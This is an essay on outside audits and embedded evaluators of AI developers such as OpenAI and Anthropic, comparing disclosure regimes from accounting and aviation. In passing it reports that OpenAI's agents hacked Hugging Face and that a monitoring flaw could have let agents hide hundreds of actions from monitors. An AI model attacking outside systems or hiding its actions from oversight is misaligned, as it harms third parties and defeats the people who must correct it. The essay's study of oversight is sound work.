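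Outside teams test AI models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that such teams have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they examined whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. These tests supplement those OpenAI runs under its own Preparedness Framework. The outside teams learn what a model can do, but not whether OpenAI ran its own tests on time or acted on the results.

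OpenAI also has a lot of say over what the public learns from outside tests. OpenAI wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it reports testers' findings "where possible and relevant".

Testers can sometimes assess a model without the developer's involvement, but auditors can't examine a company's internal records without it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025, both done without DeepSeek's involvement.

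### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has come closer to an audit by reviewing the documents in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. It began in 2025 with a pilot report on sabotage, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). It then reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development.

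METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, largely because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model could not do the work.

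METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version. METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so that readers could see what Anthropic had got wrong the first time.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* was an adequacy audit, and much of its evidence was private. The reviewers wrote that they had not judged whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of its report.

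METR has also assessed several developers at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR first wrote a private report for each company. It then wrote the public version, which gives the public some of the benefit of a private audit but includes non-public facts only if the companies had approved their release.

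### The investigation after the Hugging Face attack

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked on site at OpenAI. Reuters reported that the work was planned for two days but took six, spread over three visits. The researchers noticed gaps in the data, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their conclusions on incomplete records.

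The investigation was narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. According to METR's summary, reproduced in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, the researchers did not examine earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. So they could explain what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had broken a commitment that should have stopped them or whether its fixes would work.

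The researchers also had more transcripts than they could read. Mother Jones quotes them as saying they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which have worse judgement than human researchers.

The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is 91 pages long. OpenAI removed non-public information, but the researchers said that none of it was important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. According to Reuters, they also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they also said that their wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

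METR took no payment for this work, though it still needs developers to invite it back.

### A private audit of OpenAI's monitoring

During that investigation, METR and Redwood were also testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that one researcher from each organisation had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI had the researchers accompanied on site and lent them devices that could not leave the building.

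The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report. In October, the public got only a broad summary, and this time the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it.

OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it uses, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. In the safety case example, the auditor returned three months later to retest with a fresh sample. Without a similar retest, outsiders must rely on OpenAI's statement.

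### The September promises

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside a developer for weeks or months with access to its internal systems. He said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access", and a few days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

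Later that month, Anthropic chose its first embedded assessor, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. They had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. According to the headline of an earlier article linked in Stan (2026), *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic is paying Faculty and acknowledged in the same announcement that evaluation should not work this way.

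Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter: control over their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She would rather outsiders investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, scientists outside the industry could join the debate, and readers could tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one.

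Her objection applies more to adequacy audits than to compliance audits.

### The dispute over publication

On 13 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been trying to keep much more control than their promises allowed. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

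The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Two ideas under discussion were to have employees watch the evaluators at work and to ban evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The ban would protect secrets, but the few qualified evaluators would run out sooner, and each would find it harder to compare companies.

Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before could choose their methods and conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

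Both answers still allow the problem that evaluators fear. A contract seen by Reuters bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the fact that best explains a risk is also a trade secret, the developer can have it removed without asking for any control over the conclusion.

The next day, METR proposed rules for such work. It said developers should allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. In its proposal for assessing alignment (whether models behave as their makers intend), METR also called for a broad survey of how a developer's models misbehave, and said outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

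### Employee-like access at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

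Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

These terms are close to what Amodei promised, but METR is the only evaluator that has them. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it may give SecureBio more freedom after the review. Until then, Anthropic can block publication of a review of its own work, so it is hard to call the findings free of editorial control.

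### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's first large assessment of Anthropic was separate from the embedded arrangement and began before it. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7, while METR's equivalent figure was 1.9 because METR could include models that Anthropic had not released. METR also saw informal polls in which employees guessed that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster,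 but it treated the polls as very weak evidence.

Readers can check little of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to say so, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that "we redacted a lot" in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

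McCandlish has a point, since an explanation of what speeds up AI research is useful to anyone doing that research. But accepting his argument means the public has to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks is ideal.

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), which comes closest to a compliance finding. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra went further after reading her colleagues' work. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes her view that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold its policy sets for "dramatic acceleration".

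If a model crossed a threshold, a compliance auditor would next check whether the company did what its policy requires in that case, since the crossing would not by itself be a breach. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands relative to its policy.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as embedded assessors. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, said they would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI also said the work supported its commitments under the White House Accord.

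Apollo is to test four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for working against the company.
- Strong tests do not provoke them into it.
- They have not tried it while OpenAI was using them internally.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce is examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

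The table compares these agreements with the earlier ones.

| Arrangement | Scope | Access to staff and systems | Control over the text | What the public gets | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face attack | Agents' behaviour, mostly 7–13 July | Six days on site, transcripts | OpenAI could redact | 91-page report | METR took no fee |
| METR and Redwood, OpenAI's monitoring | Ways for agents to evade it | Code, documents, some technical staff | OpenAI could redact, and the researchers could not disclose this | Broad summary | METR takes no fee |
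| METR, pace of research at Anthropic | How far AI speeds up development | Internal data, staff interviews | Anthropic could redact, and METR could say so | Two documents, one without most of the key evidence | METR takes no fee |
| METR, embedded at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk teams | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute | METR's assessments | METR takes no fee |
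| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | More limited | Anthropic must approve publication | A pilot review so far | Not reported |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Model tests, attacks on safeguards | More limited | Anthropic reserves approval for new evaluators | Not settled when announced | Anthropic |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against the company | Six people for four months; approved staff | OpenAI can redact confidential facts, but not just because they are unfavourable | Two reports | Not reported |
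| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Model versions, training and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential facts | Findings after redaction | METR takes no fee |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of alignment tests | Six weeks; approved models, documents and researchers | OpenAI can redact confidential facts | Findings, but not on internal-only models | Not reported |
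| Goodfire at OpenAI | Inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI can redact confidential facts | Some findings as work proceeds | Not reported |

METR is funded by donations, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that developers have given it access and tokens (free use of their models), which it also uses for its own research. Goodfire's position is more delicate because, according to The Information, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

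### The complaint that access falls short

Critics immediately said that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the four assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seemed really able to talk to employees. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment was narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

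Apollo's terms limit its access to OpenAI's staff and its use of what they say. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so that employee can't report a problem to them in confidence. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In the safety case example, an assessor who learned from an interview that a monitor had left would have to find proof in the records or ask the company to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could still report the refusal.

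OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, apparently over how they had shared information while working with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

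OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors had deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging its safety claims.

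That is a fair defence of the assessments as research, since someone studying a training run may need the training records far more than the company's chat messages. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Messages and candid interviews would be some of the best evidence of whether it does.

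### Whether an audit has changed a decision

The clearest case of a developer acting on an audit is OpenAI's repair of its monitoring system. OpenAI made the repair even though the full findings were private and no law required it, as defenders of confidential audits would expect. But the review began about a week after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to improve its monitoring, and OpenAI was already expanding the system. Closing a software loophole is also much cheaper than holding back a model.

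METR's criticism of the February risk report is expected to lead to a change in a document. The criticism gave Anthropic no reason to treat the model differently, because METR agreed that the risk was very low.

No outside audit is publicly known to have delayed a release or stopped a training run. Both companies did slow some training in 2026, but Cotra describes this as a response to the summer's incidents, not to an auditor's finding. An audit may have changed a decision without the public knowing, since a board that postponed a release because of a private report would have little reason to announce it.

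### What outsiders can infer from silence

No one has published a finding that a developer broke its safety framework, or that a developer complied with all of it. How much outsiders can infer from this depends on how often companies would publish favorable findings.

Suppose an outsider thinks an audited company is equally likely to have passed or failed. If passing companies publish the result 20% of the time and failing companies never do, then silence lowers the outsider's estimate of the chance that this company passed only from 50% to 44% (0.4 ÷ 0.9). If passing companies published 90% of the time, silence would lower it to 9% (0.05 ÷ 0.55).

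An evaluator's contract with an AI developer may forbid publication whatever the result. The lack of public information about the audits that Anthropic and G42 promised is therefore probably weak evidence either way.

A published report can also leave out whether the developer kept its commitments. If Apollo finds no sign that OpenAI's models work against the company, readers will learn something important about the models, but they won't learn whether OpenAI ran every test its framework requires.

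## How the regimes compare on one breach

Suppose a developer has promised to finish testing its biology safeguard before it releases a model. In March the test needs three more weeks and a competitor is about to launch, so managers release the model and finish the test in April. The early release earns the developer an extra $4 million. The test finds nothing serious, but nobody could have known that in March.

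An auditor arrives in June and has a 60% chance of detecting the breach if given full evidence, including test logs, release records and honest answers from staff. Whether the auditor then records the breach, and what consequences the developer faces, depends on who will read the report. The figures in this example are invented.

### The same release under three kinds of audit

If the audit is private, an engineer who objected to the release is fairly willing to tell the auditor so, because the story will stay inside the company. After getting the report in July, the board committee asks managers some awkward questions, pays for extra testing and has the release software changed so that nobody can launch a model while a test is running. This costs the developer $3 million, and customers never hear of it.

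If the developer has promised to publish the results, the engineer is more careful, answering the auditor's questions but volunteering nothing. Managers spend August trying to soften the draft, arguing that the test was "substantially complete" at launch, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again may accept that wording. If the auditor refuses, the public reads in September that the developer broke its promise. The developer makes the same repairs and loses some customers, for a total cost of $8 million.

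Lawsuits could add to that. KU News' *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020) describes research that found accounting firms faced more lawsuits when published inspection reports listed deficiencies in their work. The reports made lawyers' cases look stronger once an event such as a bankruptcy had given them grounds to sue. Lundstrom, one of the researchers, also sees a benefit, because fear of lawsuits gives auditors a reason to do better audits.

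If a breach brings a fine, company lawyers prepare the engineer for her interview and sit in on it. The auditor expects the developer to challenge every sentence, and wants stronger proof before calling the early release a breach. If the auditor records a breach, an enforcement agency reads the report in September, and the public learns of the breach when the agency brings a case. The breach eventually costs the developer $20 million, including the fine, legal fees, repairs and lost business.

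| Audit | Who learns of the breach | Chance that staff and auditor record it truthfully once detected | Cost to the developer | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | The board, in July | 0.9 | $3 million | $1.62 million |
| Published | Everyone, in September | 0.6 | $8 million | $2.88 million |
| Penalised | An agency in September, everyone else later | 0.5 | $20 million | $6 million |

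The expected loss is the chance of detection (0.6) times the chance of a truthful record times the cost. Breaking the promise earns $4 million, so a developer that cares only about money breaks it under a private or published audit and keeps it under a penalised one.

### What would change the ranking

Publication deters this breach if staff and auditor record it truthfully more than 83% of the time (4 ÷ (0.6 × 8)). An auditor whom the developer neither chooses nor pays might reach that rate. The penalty no longer deters the breach if the rate falls below 33% (4 ÷ (0.6 × 20)), which could happen if lawyers keep the auditor away from the people who know about it. At these costs a private audit can't deter the breach at all, since even a perfectly truthful one would cost the developer only $1.8 million on average.

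A small fine can be worse than none. Suppose a legislature adds a $1 million fine, the Illinois maximum for a first violation, to a published audit, and the threat of the fine reduces truthful recording from 60% to 50%. A recorded breach now costs the company $9 million, but its expected loss falls from $2.88 million to $2.7 million. With recording at 50%, the fine would have to exceed $1.6 million to raise the expected loss above its original level.

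Delay also weakens a penalty. If managers discount future costs by 10% a year, a $20 million penalty that arrives five years after the breach counts as $12.4 million when they decide. The expected loss falls to $3.7 million, so the developer releases early.

These calculations apply only to developers that break promises deliberately. If the managers had misread the test schedule, the threat of a fine would have done less to stop them, and how often the auditor records the mistake would matter more. A private audit records the most breaches, at 54% (0.6 × 0.9), compared with 36% for a published audit and 30% for one with penalties.

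This comparison assumes 100 breaches and developers that correct every breach an auditor records. A private audit leaves 46 uncorrected. The penalty prevents the deliberate breaches but leaves 70% of the mistakes uncorrected. It therefore leaves fewer breaches uncorrected than the private audit only if fewer than about 66 of the 100 are mistakes (46 ÷ 0.7).

In AI, nobody has measured how often staff and auditors record a breach truthfully, how much a recorded breach harms a developer, or how many breaches are mistakes. INPO's tactful reports suggest that candour falls as the audience grows, but they don't show by how much. Other industries have avoided choosing between candour and pressure by mixing the regimes.

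### Publishing only what the company fails to correct

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created to oversee financial auditors, inspects their work. It publishes the serious faults it finds in individual audits but initially keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control private. According to the PCAOB's *Remediation* page, those criticisms become public only if the firm does not address them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

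The PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) explains how firms respond to inspectors' criticism. Inspectors expect the largest firms to send a written plan within 60 days. By the end of the year, the firm has to show what it has done. The inspectors check whether the firm has made a real change and whether that change addresses the criticism, is well designed, is in operation and is effective. The board then decides whether the firm has done enough. A firm that loses has 30 days to ask the SEC for a review, and unless the SEC overturns the decision, the PCAOB publishes the criticism.

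"Reasonable progress" can be enough if the firm could not have finished the repair within a year. Inspectors expect more when the same criticism recurs, and may then reject a remedy that consists only of training and internal messages.

This arrangement deals with a board that reads a private report and does nothing. In the example, once the auditor has recorded the early release, the developer can repair its release process for $3 million or let the finding become public and lose $8 million, so it makes the repair. But the rule would not have prevented the release, because a developer that knows it can keep the finding private by making the repair expects to lose at most $1.8 million, and the release earns it $4 million.

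A safety framework could therefore treat the two kinds of failure differently. An empty monitoring post suits a private grace period, since filling the post largely solves the problem. The developer should have to publish the finding about the late test at once, because finishing the test in April doesn't undo the three weeks in which the public used an untested model.

The American rule has a mixed record. In February 2025 the PCAOB published a criticism from its 2021 inspection of Deloitte, about staff who had not reported their financial holdings. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues* reports that inspectors had found the same problem in each of the three previous years. Deloitte's own checks had found that 20% of partners and principals had failed to report financial relationships, compared with 26% in 2018. Deloitte said it had begun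 a multi-year effort to improve, including new technology. Deloitte evidently had not fixed the problem quickly despite the threat of publication, and clients who relied on the public report learned of it more than three years late.

Publishing these criticisms may have had little additional effect. Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich (2018), in *Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information*, found no evidence that clients reacted when the PCAOB released them, although earlier research had found that they did. Firms criticised for how they were managed lost market share after the repair period ended but before the PCAOB published the criticisms, so clients seem to have known about the problems already.

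Smaller accounting firms could also leave the regime by giving up their registration. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* (Udeh, 2017) examined 158 such disclosures and found that the number of published deficiencies affected smaller firms' decisions to do so. A firm that gives up its registration can no longer audit listed companies, whereas a developer that leaves the Accord can keep selling its models.

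Readers can also mistake publication for a judgement on the firm as a whole. PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* describes it as a judgement only on whether the firm made enough effort on particular criticisms during the 12 months. The board still uses the rule, and on 1 September, PCAOB (2026) added previously private passages to two older reports because the firm had not dealt with certain problems in time.

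AI developers would need a much shorter deadline, because a model may be obsolete after a year. They would also need somebody to decide whether a repair is good enough, and an auditor who wants to keep the client is a poor choice for that. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. Such a body could also judge repairs.

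### Publishing a list of who passed

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, runs a safety audit called the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA). Auditors check an airline against a common manual of standards, and the airline has to correct every failure to meet a required standard before IATA adds it to a public register. It must pass further audits to stay there. The audit report stays confidential unless the airline agrees to share it, for example with another airline that wants to sell seats on its flights. IATA's own members have to be on the register.

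Passengers and business partners can see when an airline is missing from a register and ask why. They learn less from a nuclear plant's announcement that WANO has visited, since Homewood and colleagues note that a plant may announce the visit while the results stay confidential. The PCAOB instead lists the firms that did not address its criticisms in time.

IATA has reported lower accident rates for registered airlines than for others. This is weak evidence that the audits prevent accidents, because a well-run airline is both safer and more likely to pass.

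A register would be harder to make work for AI, because listing developers that had each passed an audit of their own framework would reward whoever promised least. Listed developers would have to meet a common minimum, such as finishing specified safeguard tests before release. Each entry could also give the version of the framework, the date, how thorough the audit was and what it didn't cover.

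In the example, the register's operator would suspend the developer's entry when the auditor reports the early release. If staff and auditor record the breach truthfully 70% of the time, the total cost has to exceed about $9.5 million to deter it (4 ÷ 0.42). Repairs account for $3 million of that, so if the developer loses $2 million of business for every month off the register, the suspension has to last more than about three and a quarter months. A rule that restores the entry as soon as the developer fixes the problem would be too lenient, because this developer could change its release software in a few weeks.

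The register also records only a pass or a fail, so an auditor who might have recorded a minor failure in a detailed report may prefer to overlook it if recording it would take the client off the register. A "pass with corrections due" category would reduce that pressure but make the register more complicated.

### Sharing the report under confidentiality

A bank that wants to build on a developer's model needs to know more than that the developer passed an audit. Software companies often satisfy such customers with a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the company's controls over security and sometimes other matters, such as privacy. The more thorough type covers several months and lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions found. Companies advertise that they have such a report but show it only to readers who sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to Homewood and colleagues,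 Anthropic and OpenAI already share some information in this way.

This design gives detail to people who can use it while keeping it from competitors and attackers. A report on a safety framework could list each promised test, its completion date and the model's release date, so a customer would see that one model was released three weeks early. Under the middle package that Homewood and colleagues suggest, the public would learn the overall result, and business customers, industry bodies and government would receive a summary.

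Homewood and colleagues suggest also giving employees a lightly redacted version of the auditor's report under a non-disclosure agreement. The engineer who objected in March would then find out whether the auditor had recorded the early release and, if not, could raise the omission with the board.

Other developers may be the most useful readers. Some companies' frameworks define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released, so a developer may skip a test because it suspects its rivals have skipped it too. In the example, managers might have waited if they had seen reliable evidence that the competitor was finishing its tests. But they would have needed that evidence before the launch, and a yearly report would usually come too late.

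It is hard to say how much SOC 2 reports improve security, because companies that already have good controls can get a favourable report more easily. The study by Buslepp and colleagues is somewhat encouraging, because the clients in it seem to have acted on what they knew before the public could. But those clients were choosing an auditor for their own accounts, and few customers of an AI developer have as direct an interest in whether its biology safeguard works.

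If truthful recording stays at 80% under a restricted report, the developer must stand to lose more than $8.3 million (4 ÷ 0.48) to be deterred from releasing early. Repairs account for $3 million of that, so customers would have to withdraw at least $5.3 million of business. A few large customers could do that, but confidentiality stops them from warning the others. Their agreements should at least let them tell a regulator about an uncorrected failure.

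### Giving the government the full report

A developer can also send the full report to a government body and publish a summary. Homewood and colleagues think this would give officials a better understanding of the industry, and officials could vouch for the audit to people who haven't seen the full report. They also warn that companies may censor themselves when a body close to a regulator reads the full report.

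The full report would then reach somebody with legal powers, a step that private audits lack. Illinois will come close, though its officials will see a redacted version. The Accord does not come close, and none of the milestones announced in December changes that.

How well this deters a breach depends on how often the agency acts. Suppose that staff and the auditor each record the early release truthfully 60% of the time. If both do, the developer pays $3 million for repairs, and another $20 million if the agency takes up the case. To deter the breach, the agency has to act on more than about 41% of the findings it receives. If it acts on a quarter, the developer's expected loss is only $2.88 million (0.36 × $8 million), the same as for the published audit.

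The public may not be able to tell whether the agency is doing its job. The PCAOB sees far more of an accounting firm's work than it publishes. In August 2026 its public reports showed that inspectors had found serious deficiencies in 8% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2025, down from 20% in 2024. At Ernst & Young the rate fell from 28% to 5%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of such a large overall drop happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the overall rate would have been 14% to 17%.

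The firms may have improved that much. But the SEC had also replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The commentary suggests that the regulator has become more lenient, but calls this speculation because the law keeps the inspection process secret. The PCAOB had published a staff study explaining the previous year's improvement but published none this time. Unlike ordinary investors, audit committees can ask their own accounting firm whether the regulator dropped any findings from the draft.

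They may soon see even less. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reports that the new board plans to inspect firms' quality-control systems instead of looking for deficiencies in particular audits. Criticisms of those systems, unlike deficiencies in particular audits, are private at first.

Canada's audit regulator, CPAB (2026), began publishing reports on individual firms in March 2026. The share of audit files with significant problems had already fallen from 34% in 2023 to 24% in 2024 and 23% in 2025. Most of that drop came before the new rules took effect in March 2025, so firms can apparently improve while only the regulator and a few others know their individual results. CPAB credits its emphasis on firms' quality systems, but the figures alone can't show whether that was the cause.

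A government body that holds full reports also holds confidential information that others may want to steal. In *Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss*, McKenna, Pevzner and colleagues studied a scandal in which confidential PCAOB inspection information leaked to KPMG. They found that clients left KPMG at a higher rate after the affair became public in 2017. An AI agency would have to protect developers' secrets from everyone else and, just as carefully, keep the auditor's test questions and planned samples from the developers.

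An agency that receives the full audit of a safety framework could publish how many breaches auditors reported, how many the developers corrected, how many the agency itself pursued and how often it overruled an auditor. In the example, the public would then learn that one developer had released a model before finishing a promised test and that the agency had taken no action, even if the agency withheld the developer's name.
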